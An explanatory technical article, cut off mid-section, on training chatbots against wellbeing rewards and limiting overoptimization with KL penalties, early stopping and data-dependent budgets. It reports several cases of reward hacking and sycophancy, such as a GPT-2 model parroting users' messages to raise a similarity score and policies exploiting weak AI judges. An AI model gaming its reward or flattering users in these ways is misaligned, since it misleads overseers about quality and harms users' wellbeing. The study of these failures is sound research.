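# Limiting Optimization Pressure on Chatbot Wellbeing Rewards: KL Penalties, Early Stopping and Quantilization

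## What a wellbeing reward is and why training on it can backfire

Developers train chatbots by scoring replies and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually meant to reflect whether people find a reply correct, clear or pleasant to read. A wellbeing reward is a score meant to reflect how users' lives go, which is further removed from the reply itself. The motive is that many people now bring personal matters to chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% a product made for companionship.

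Training a chatbot requires a score for each reply within seconds, but changes in a user's wellbeing show up over weeks, and only if someone asks. Developers therefore train on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with wellbeing. This can backfire because training is very good at finding replies that score well on the proxy without improving the user's wellbeing.

### How a chatbot learns from a score

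A language model assigns a probability to each possible next reply in a conversation and draws one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning from rewards, this probability distribution is called the policy. Reward training starts from a version called the reference model, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as the strong, general model from the previous training stage.

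Next, people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. A second language model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices so that it can score any reply without human input. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the simplest adjustment, which is the same update as in ordinary text-prediction training except that each reply counts in proportion to its reward. Developers repeat these steps over many batches of conversations and call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

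Suppose a user writes that her sister has ignored her messages for two days and asks whether to cut her off, and the model has only two possible replies. Reply A agrees that the silence is cruel and tells her she deserves better. Reply B sympathizes and asks what else might explain the silence. The reference model gives each reply half the time. Users rate A at 8 out of 10 and B at 6, so the average rating is 7. After some training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and the average rises to 7.8. The developer sees an improvement, but the calculation doesn't include the state of the sisters' relationship.

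Since training changes probabilities, comparing the new probabilities with the old ones shows how far it has gone. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y$ runs over the possible replies, $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. It is the average log ratio of new to old probability, taken over the replies that the trained policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an unchanged policy scores zero. In the example, $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161$, or about 0.37 nats. Replies that used to be rare cost more to promote. Had the reference model given reply A only once in a hundred times, raising it to one time in two would come to about 1.61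 nats.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether the change is good, because the formula doesn't include the replies' effects on people. A policy that put 90% probability on reply B, the one that asks about the sister, would also be 0.37 nats from the reference model. Practitioners still monitor KL divergence closely, and Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

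Goodhart's law describes this danger. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, overoptimization, from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy earns more reward even on new conversations, but the reward was never quite the right measure. Testing on new conversations therefore won't expose the problem if the test uses the same score. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that a reward model happens to score highly. Quality typically improves for a while before it declines, which makes the decline easy to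 miss. When the score reflects how people feel about a reply, flattery is the obvious way to raise it, as users of GPT-4o found after an update in April 2025.

### Wellbeing rewards from cheap to costly

The easiest score to collect is the rating a user gives on the spot. Kirk and colleagues effectively tested this kind of rating. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make it more or less inclined to form a relationship with the user. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and a month of use had no discernible effect on validated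 scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing. A developer who collected ratings after the first conversation, roughly as standard preference training does, would have trained toward the relationship-seeking versions, even though their appeal later faded.

Immediate reactions can also make a chat look worse than it was. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Those who received advice felt worse just afterwards than the hobby group, but the difference had gone two to three weeks later. A mood score taken at the end of the chat would have penalized advice that did no lasting harm and, on the measures used, no particular good.

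An AI judge costs little more than collecting a user's click and can grade replies without fatigue. The developer writes a rubric, and a language model grades each reply against it. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), the judge gives whole-number marks for empathy, quality of information, naturalness and choice of support strategy. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on a psychological theory of empathy as a two-way process. It grades how well the supporter understands and expresses understanding, how the person seeking help receives it, and how the exchange looks to a bystander. In a blinded study, 70% of users preferred the resulting replies, though this too was an immediate preference.

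Judges of this kind see only the transcript. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to either no AI or twelve conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI. The harm reported in the title arose in participants' dealings with other people, so a rubric that scores replies would miss it. Judges are also less reliable on unfamiliar data, which matters because reward training pushes a policy toward replies that were rare before. An empathy reward model in *Echo-N1* (2025) was right 93.3% of the time on data like its training data and 69% of the time on unfamiliar data.

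The next option, which takes somewhat more work, is to score each turn for markers that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) suggest scoring whether a reply helps the user live with an ambiguous situation instead of resolving it too early, whether it invites her to see another person's side, and whether it keeps comfort separate from endorsement. Reply B to the woman with the silent sister would score well on all three, and Reply A would score badly. The markers are easy to score, but psychologists still need time and follow-up data to show that they predict the outcomes people care about.

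Anderson and colleagues rank a model that predicts how a conversation will end from its turns so far as even more expensive. Its predictions can turn one distant result into a reward for every turn through potential-based shaping. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with a simpler quantity in place of a prediction. An AI judge tracks a simulated user's unmet need for empathy with three numbers, and their distance $\phi$ from zero measures how far the user is from feeling supported. The reward for turn $t$ is $\phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$. When these rewards are summed over a conversation, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\phi_0 - \phi_T$, so the total reward equals the total progress while each turn still gets its own share.

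The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, the empathy benchmark from which Zhang and colleagues had built their training environment. The same model gained less than two points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence. Those tests measure somewhat different skills, so the gap does not prove that the model gamed the reward, but gaming would produce this pattern. A single language model both played the user and graded the replies. Shaping spreads a target over the turns without improving the target, a limit that Anderson and colleagues also point out.

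The last candidate is follow-up outcomes, where somebody asks the user days or weeks later how things are going. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people to judge their lives as a whole. These measures come closest to true wellbeing of all the candidates, but the effects found so far are small. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial with university students at several institutions, found standardized effects of 0.03 on loneliness and 0.04 on belonging. The largest difference in emotional health between randomized groups in the Kirk trial was 0.06 standard deviations. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 between two versions of a chatbot, a developer needs about 4,400 people per version, or somewhat fewer after adjusting for how each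 person started out. That is feasible for testing a finished product, but it makes follow-up outcomes nearly useless as a reward for a single reply. They also leave out effects on people other than the user, such as the sister.

### The case for a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues therefore propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it optimizes and evaluates for long-term wellbeing instead of next-turn approval. They would leave the default mode unchanged, since immediate preference is a sensible target for summaries or code.

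Their argument starts from how developers collect preference labels. A rater sees one exchange and picks the reply that seems more supportive, which is often the one that agrees with the user. Revenue from usage and retention also favors such replies. Developers could in principle correct for this by rewarding later outcomes, but they would then face the credit-assignment problem in reinforcement learning. When a result arrives weeks after the conversation, the learning algorithm cannot cleanly tell which of many replies contributed to it, and the signal becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows. Optimization then favors signals that are dense and available, such as engagement or perceived warmth. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably just busy is harmless. Repeating it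 for weeks delays an honest look at the situation, but labels on single turns never penalize this.

In the proposed mode, the user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through with the user, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain why whenever it pushes back, and the user could overrule it.

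The paper answers several objections. Some people hold that ordinary preference training is the right default because most people want a pleasant, unobtrusive assistant, but an opt-in mode leaves that default in place. Others think better product design would be enough without changing training, but the paper argues that the design would be working against a model still trained for approval. The paper answers the charge of paternalism by pointing to choice, reversibility and stated reasons, though it concedes that labels and defaults steer people anyway.

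Anderson and colleagues give their weakest answer to the remaining objection, that long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive to train on. They agree that measurement is hard, call for minimal, opt-in signals that preserve privacy, and point out that nobody audits the current alternative, training on engagement, either. These points are true, but they do not show that the follow-up signal is strong enough to train on, and the trials above suggest that it often is not. Perhaps for that reason, they propose using follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only where researchers have validated them. In practice, a wellbeing mode would therefore rely largely on proxies that are easier to measure. They ask developers to put explicit bounds on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation, but do not say how hard to train on the wellbeing signal itself.

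### What two published systems reward

In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer long Chinese posts from people in distress. They first used 200 examples reviewed by a psychology professional to teach it a format in which it works through the writer's emotions, beliefs and intentions before answering. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that has two parts, each scored 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the output has all the required sections, and the second is 1 if the answer is close enough to the question in an embedding space, a numerical map that places related texts near each other. The researchers had shaped this space so that counselors' replies sit nearer to the question than generic phrases or replies in the wrong emotional tone.

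So a reply earns full marks if it has the right layout and is on topic in the way a counselor's reply is. This is a reasonable goal, and because the threshold is all-or-nothing, a model gains nothing by chasing extreme similarity. But these criteria fall far short of "genuinely beneficial", the phrase Yao and colleagues use for their aim. To evaluate the replies, they had 20 members of the public, rather than the people who wrote the posts, rank six models' replies to 100 posts. Empathy-R1 came first 44.3% of the time and the runner-up 16.3%. The paper's conclusion reports this 2.7-fold difference as "nearly four times".

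The second system is smaller and its flaws are easier to see. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on scenes from *In Treatment*, a television series about a therapist. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, and a reward that adds up five scores:

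| What the score measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match between the emotion label that the model prints after its reply and the label in the data | 1.2 |
| Fluency, with deductions for repetition | 1.1 |
| Similarity of the reply to the user's own message | 1.1 |
| Empathy, according to a text classifier | 0.7 |
| Positive sentiment, according to another classifier | 0.7 |

Zhang and Ive combined several scores to keep the model from gaming any one of them, but it still did. When a user says that an ex keeps texting and they don't know how to respond, the model sometimes asks whether they are not sure how to respond. Repeating the message raises the similarity score, which Zhang and Ive suspect they weighted too heavily. The model's emotion label was correct 99.3% of the time, but therapists in the data are mostly neutral, and the model had drifted toward neutral as its default. An AI judge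 rated its practical helpfulness 1.49 out of 5, against 1.48 before reinforcement learning. The tiny model and hand-picked weights explain part of this, but models can game a reward without either.

Both teams also used a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving away from the reference model. In the second case the parroting appeared despite the penalty, and Zhang and Ive did not report how a stronger penalty or a shorter run would have affected it. Anyone who trains on a wellbeing reward has to choose how strong a penalty to use and how long to train, because every such reward is wrong in some cases. Does optimizing the reward less protect users, and how much real help do they lose as a result?

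## Measuring how far training can go before quality falls

To decide how hard to train on a wellbeing reward, a developer has to find the point where replies stop improving as the score rises. Finding it with human judges is expensive, because each amount of training produces a different chatbot that needs many judgments, and chatbots with similar amounts of training differ only slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model. Their models are very small by current standards, but later researchers still copy the design.

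### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Gao and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Their "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The starting policy wrote two replies to the same prompt, and the researchers labeled the one that the gold model scored higher as the preferred reply. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and set a tenth aside for checking. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest to predict which reply the gold model scored higher.

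They then optimized a policy against each proxy, once using reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, and once using best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model stays unchanged but writes n replies, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization pressure. Throughout, the researchers also scored the replies with the gold model, which neither method used. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and measured gold scores in standard deviations.

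For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the reference model depends only on n and equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. It is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 replies and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked these answers as n grew:

| Replies drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
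|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls smoothly, but the score on a single prompt can jump around, as it does in this example. A developer who reads a few transcripts from a training run can't tell whether the run has passed the peak. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

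### The two curves and their peaks

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two short formulas fit the averages:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how much the proxy's errors lower it as the policy moves away from the starting policy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point,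 where its slope is infinite.

The peak is the point where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, and for best-of-n it is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. Setting each to zero gives

$$d^*_{\mathrm{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

Substituting these back gives the largest attainable gain, which is $\beta d^*$ for reinforcement learning and $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ for best-of-n. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

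The following examples use made-up constants to show how the formulas behave. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, with a gain of one standard deviation. That is 4 nats, or choosing the best of about 150 replies. Reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ peaks at $d = 2.72$, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. If a better proxy lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak would move to 20 nats. The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak very sensitive to the fitted constants, so a team that estimates them from a few short runs should allow a wide margin around its predicted stopping point.

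Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. In the first, the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, so high proxy scores are partly due to noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, a reply with a proxy score 2 points above average will typically have a gold score only 1 point above average. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, an effect they connect with $\alpha$. But if the noise is bell-shaped or tightly bounded, the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so such noise can't explain a decline.

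They attribute the decline, and hence most of $\beta$, to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length in answers longer than any it was trained on, where extra length no longer helps. A wellbeing reward could fail in the same way with reassurance. Some reassurance is associated with better replies in almost any set of supportive conversations, and a reward model trained on them has no examples showing when more reassurance stops helping.

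### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow more optimization. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ shrank steadily as the parameter count grew, so the peak moved farther out and higher.

More data also helps, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. The average loss on held-out data was 0.686 at 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 at 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training four times over on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no improvement in gold score, so reusing labels can't make up for having too few. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier, although the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

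The size of the chatbot made surprisingly little difference to how far training could go before quality fell. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, both much smaller than the policies behind current chatbots.

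The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimization depending on the method. Best-of-n sampling searches close to the reference model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Quality therefore improves and then declines at much larger KL divergences in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. A policy can also move far from the reference model in ways the reward ignores, such as how it greets people, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal.

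So a KL limit of 4 nats found with best-of-n tests would stop a PPO run much too early. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. KL divergence is still a good guide within a single method, and in their runs a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

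### Later tests of the curve

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and a single setting controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. Because there is no proxy score to maximize, one might expect no overoptimization.

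Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used each method to train open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers used each model's win rate in place of the gold score. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Loosely constrained models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization.

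Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well as Gao's formula, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate without settling the exact formula. Smaller models overoptimized sooner, which seems to conflict with Gao's finding on policy size. The likely reason is that a DPO policy also serves as its own reward model, so a smaller policy has a cruder reward model.

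Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can fit the preference data equally well. Suppose one rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2, another prefers reply 2 to reply 1, and nobody has compared reply 3 with anything. DPO's training loss is equally low for a policy that splits its probability between replies 1 and 2 and for a policy that always gives reply 3. Training can therefore move probability to replies that no rater has judged. Within a given model size, accuracy on preference pairs was not discernibly related to summary quality. A team that uses DPO on wellbeing preferences needs a separate measure of quality to find the peak, because it can't locate the peak from training statistics.

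Reinforcement learning against AI judges produces the same pattern in more recent models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy checklists for medical and science questions. The proxy was a single AI judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For reference, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, not used in training, graded the replies against the same checklists.

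With the weaker judge, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the checklist points that the weaker judge had newly begun to credit. On medical questions, the share of these points that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved similarly, which agrees with Gao's result on policy size.

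True quality often rises and then falls as optimization pressure increases, but not always. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyze best-of-n sampling and some closely related methods mathematically. They conclude that average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall throughout. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad, because average quality can have several peaks if quality goes up and down repeatedly as the proxy score increases. If quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, average quality under best-of-n has at most one peak, and a team can find it from a sample of replies that have both a proxy and a true score.

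Where a proxy's errors fall matters as much as how large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in an artificial model with a handful of possible replies and an average true reward that starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates bad replies that the model rarely gives. Selecting by that proxy first raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it toward 0.10, which is the usual pattern. A second proxy has the same maximum error, but on a reply that the model already gives often. With that proxy, even a method with a tightly limited range of adjustment ends at a true reward of 0.04, while its proxy score reaches 0.87.

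Wellbeing rewards probably resemble the latter proxy. Chatbots already give agreeable replies often, and making a common reply more common adds little KL divergence. In the example of the silent sister, raising the probability of the flattering reply from 50% to 90% added only 0.37 nats. A small KL budget therefore protects well against strange replies but much less well against flattery.

### How much data a budget needs

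More comparisons clearly helped in Gao's experiments, but the researchers could not describe the relationship as neatly as the one with proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed a formula for the effect of comparisons in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

They imagine a large stock of possible replies, each with a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given conversation makes a random fraction $p$ of the replies relevant. The reference model chooses among the relevant ones without regard to quality. The developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons and may move the policy at most $K$ nats from the reference model. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in average quality, $\Delta$, then has a ceiling:

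$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Leaving constants aside, the attainable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

The proof derives a separate upper bound for each and then combines them. The bound for $K$ comes from a standard inequality in information theory. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference model can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. This bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Intuitively, excellent replies are rare under the reference model, and making rare replies more likely increases the KL divergence.

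The ceiling for $M$ comes from counting the compared replies. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given conversation. The developer knows nothing about replies outside the comparisons, so choosing one of them yields only average quality. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the mean, and taking $N$ to be about $2pM$ gives the logarithm of $M$ in the formula.

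Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which a developer comes close to the ceiling. The developer compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ replies once, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks all the replies. For each conversation, the policy draws about $e^K$ of the relevant replies at random and gives the user the highest-ranked. When $K$ and the number of useful comparisons are both large, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. If raters sometimes make mistakes, the developer can rank replies by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the gain grows at the same rate with a smaller constant.

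The theorem puts an upper limit on the gain in quality but does not predict that quality will eventually fall. An ideal proxy in this model would be the best possible estimate of each reply's quality given the comparisons, and optimizing that estimate never lowers quality on average. The gain levels off once $K$ passes $\ln M$. Trained reward models fall short of that ideal, so in practice training past that point can lower quality as well as waste effort.

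Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula with a larger version of Gao's experiment. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had the reference model write 600 replies to each, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For the test, they drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n sampling with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

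For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The gain therefore clearly grows much more slowly than the data. The evidence for $\sqrt{\ln M}$ over $\ln M$ is weaker, because a curve in $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, however, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

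The researchers repeated the test with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones. They also repeated it with exponential tilting, which reweights the reference model's replies by proxy score and approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The abstract gives the quality of fit as 97% to 99%, but across all ten settings it ranged from 94.7% to 99.2%, with the noisy labels at the lower end. The researchers did not train a policy or collect human labels, and about a third of the prompts were about coding.

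The practical rule is to let the KL budget grow in proportion to $\ln M$. The team risks overoptimizing if it exceeds this budget and misses improvements its data could support if it stays below it. Increasing $M$ from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises $\ln M$ from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the budget and raises the attainable gain by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4.

That figure assumes that comparisons transfer well between conversations. If only one in a hundred compared replies is relevant to a given conversation, the same increase raises $\ln(pM)$ from 2.3 to 9.2 and doubles the gain. The fitted curves also include a constant term, so measured ratios can differ from the theoretical one. Because reinforcement learning uses nats much faster than best-of-n, a team has to measure the constant of proportionality for its own method.

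### Running the test on a wellbeing reward

A team could run the same experiment with follow-up outcomes as the gold. It would go roughly as follows.

1. The team records conversations between the reference model and consenting users, and asks the users weeks later how they are doing, for example with the PERMA Profiler. It trains a large model to predict these answers from the transcripts and checks the predictions on users whom it held back. This is the gold reward model, and training must never use it.
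2. It builds a ladder of policies under increasing pressure from the wellbeing reward. Best-of-n with n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 gives rungs at 0, 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. If the team plans to use reinforcement learning, it also needs saved versions from a training run, plotted on a separate curve.
3. It scores every rung with both the wellbeing reward and the gold model on the same set of conversations, fits a curve to the lower rungs and checks whether the curve predicts the upper ones.
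4. It randomly assigns real users to the reference model, the rung at the predicted peak and one rung beyond it, and follows them up.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), by the developers of the mental health chatbot Ash, describes a method that could be used for the third step. It replays the same 1,500 openings from real, anonymized conversations in every test condition and has a simulated user continue them, so that only the chatbot differs. The paper's outcome model predicts whether the user will come back. A wellbeing test could use the same replay method but would need a different outcome, because a person who feels better may have no reason to come back, while one who has grown dependent on the chatbot will.

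Immediate ratings are not enough, because the benefits they capture can fade. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. That difference shrank over repeated sessions, as did the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions.

Follow-ups are hard to get, though. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a study that asked people to rate chatbot conversations at the time and again about two days later. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly, and it mostly fell.

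At about 4,400 people per version, as calculated earlier, the last step of the test needs about 13,200 users who answer the follow-up. If 39% answer, as in that study, the team has to recruit about 34,000. Locating the peak precisely would take many more, because curves are flat near the top and halving the difference between two rungs quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

Outcome data are also poorly suited to training a reward model. If two versions of a chatbot differ by 0.06 standard deviations, as in the Kirk trial, and a team compares one user of each, the user of the better version reports the better outcome only about 51.7% of the time. Even the noisy labels in Aouad's experiment matched the error-free ones about two times in three. The information in a label grows roughly with the square of how far its accuracy exceeds 50%, so it takes about 90 outcome comparisons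 to provide as much information as one of those noisy labels.

Aouad and colleagues make no such adjustment, so their ceiling is the same for clean and noisy labels. Treating the noise as a ninetyfold cut in the data would lower $\ln M$ by about 4.5. A team with 300,000 comparisons would go from 12.6 to 8.1, which is tolerable. A team with 1,000 would go from 6.9 to 2.4, shrinking its budget by about two thirds. It would also have fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons at which Gao's proxies began to learn anything, even with noise-free labels.

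$M$ counts comparisons made by the gold standard, so training on plentiful labels from an AI judge doesn't by itself justify a larger budget. A million of those labels would justify a large budget if the aim were to score well with that judge, but they give no assurance about outcomes the judge can't observe.

Gao and colleagues name the same gap as the main limitation of their work. They measured how far a proxy departs from the labels, but their setup could not capture how far the labels depart from what people intend, as when raters choose options that only appear to match their intent. For wellbeing, the second gap is likely to be the larger of the two, since a user can sincerely prefer the reply that flatters her.

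Checks that need fewer resources have the same weakness. Lambert describes one in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize against one model and track the score from the other. In the run he shows, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second at about 150,000 training samples. The method detects errors that only one reward model makes, but if the raters in both halves like flattery, flattery will raise both scores.

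Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem with their stronger judge. Judges that graded by the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges that graded without one preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness, and its factual accuracy, conciseness and relevance had declined. A gold standard for wellbeing therefore can't use the same rubric as the reward it is meant to check.

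Scarce follow-ups are better used to choose among the five policies in the ladder than to train a reward model. This choice takes far less information than learning to rank every possible reply, and averaging each policy's results over thousands of users reduces the noise that makes a single comparison nearly worthless.

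## Setting a penalty for moving away from a reference model

After a team estimates how far it can train, it needs a way to keep the policy within that distance. The usual tool is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Lambert calls it the most popular safeguard of its kind, and most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include it.

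### The penalized objective and its solution

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. For each conversation $x$, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the wellbeing reward and $\beta$ is the price of one nat in reward points. Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), write the price as $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty there. In practice the algorithm charges for each token (a word or part of a word) as the policy writes it. The charge is $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's. The reward usually arrives only at the end of the reply.

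The best policy has a simple form:

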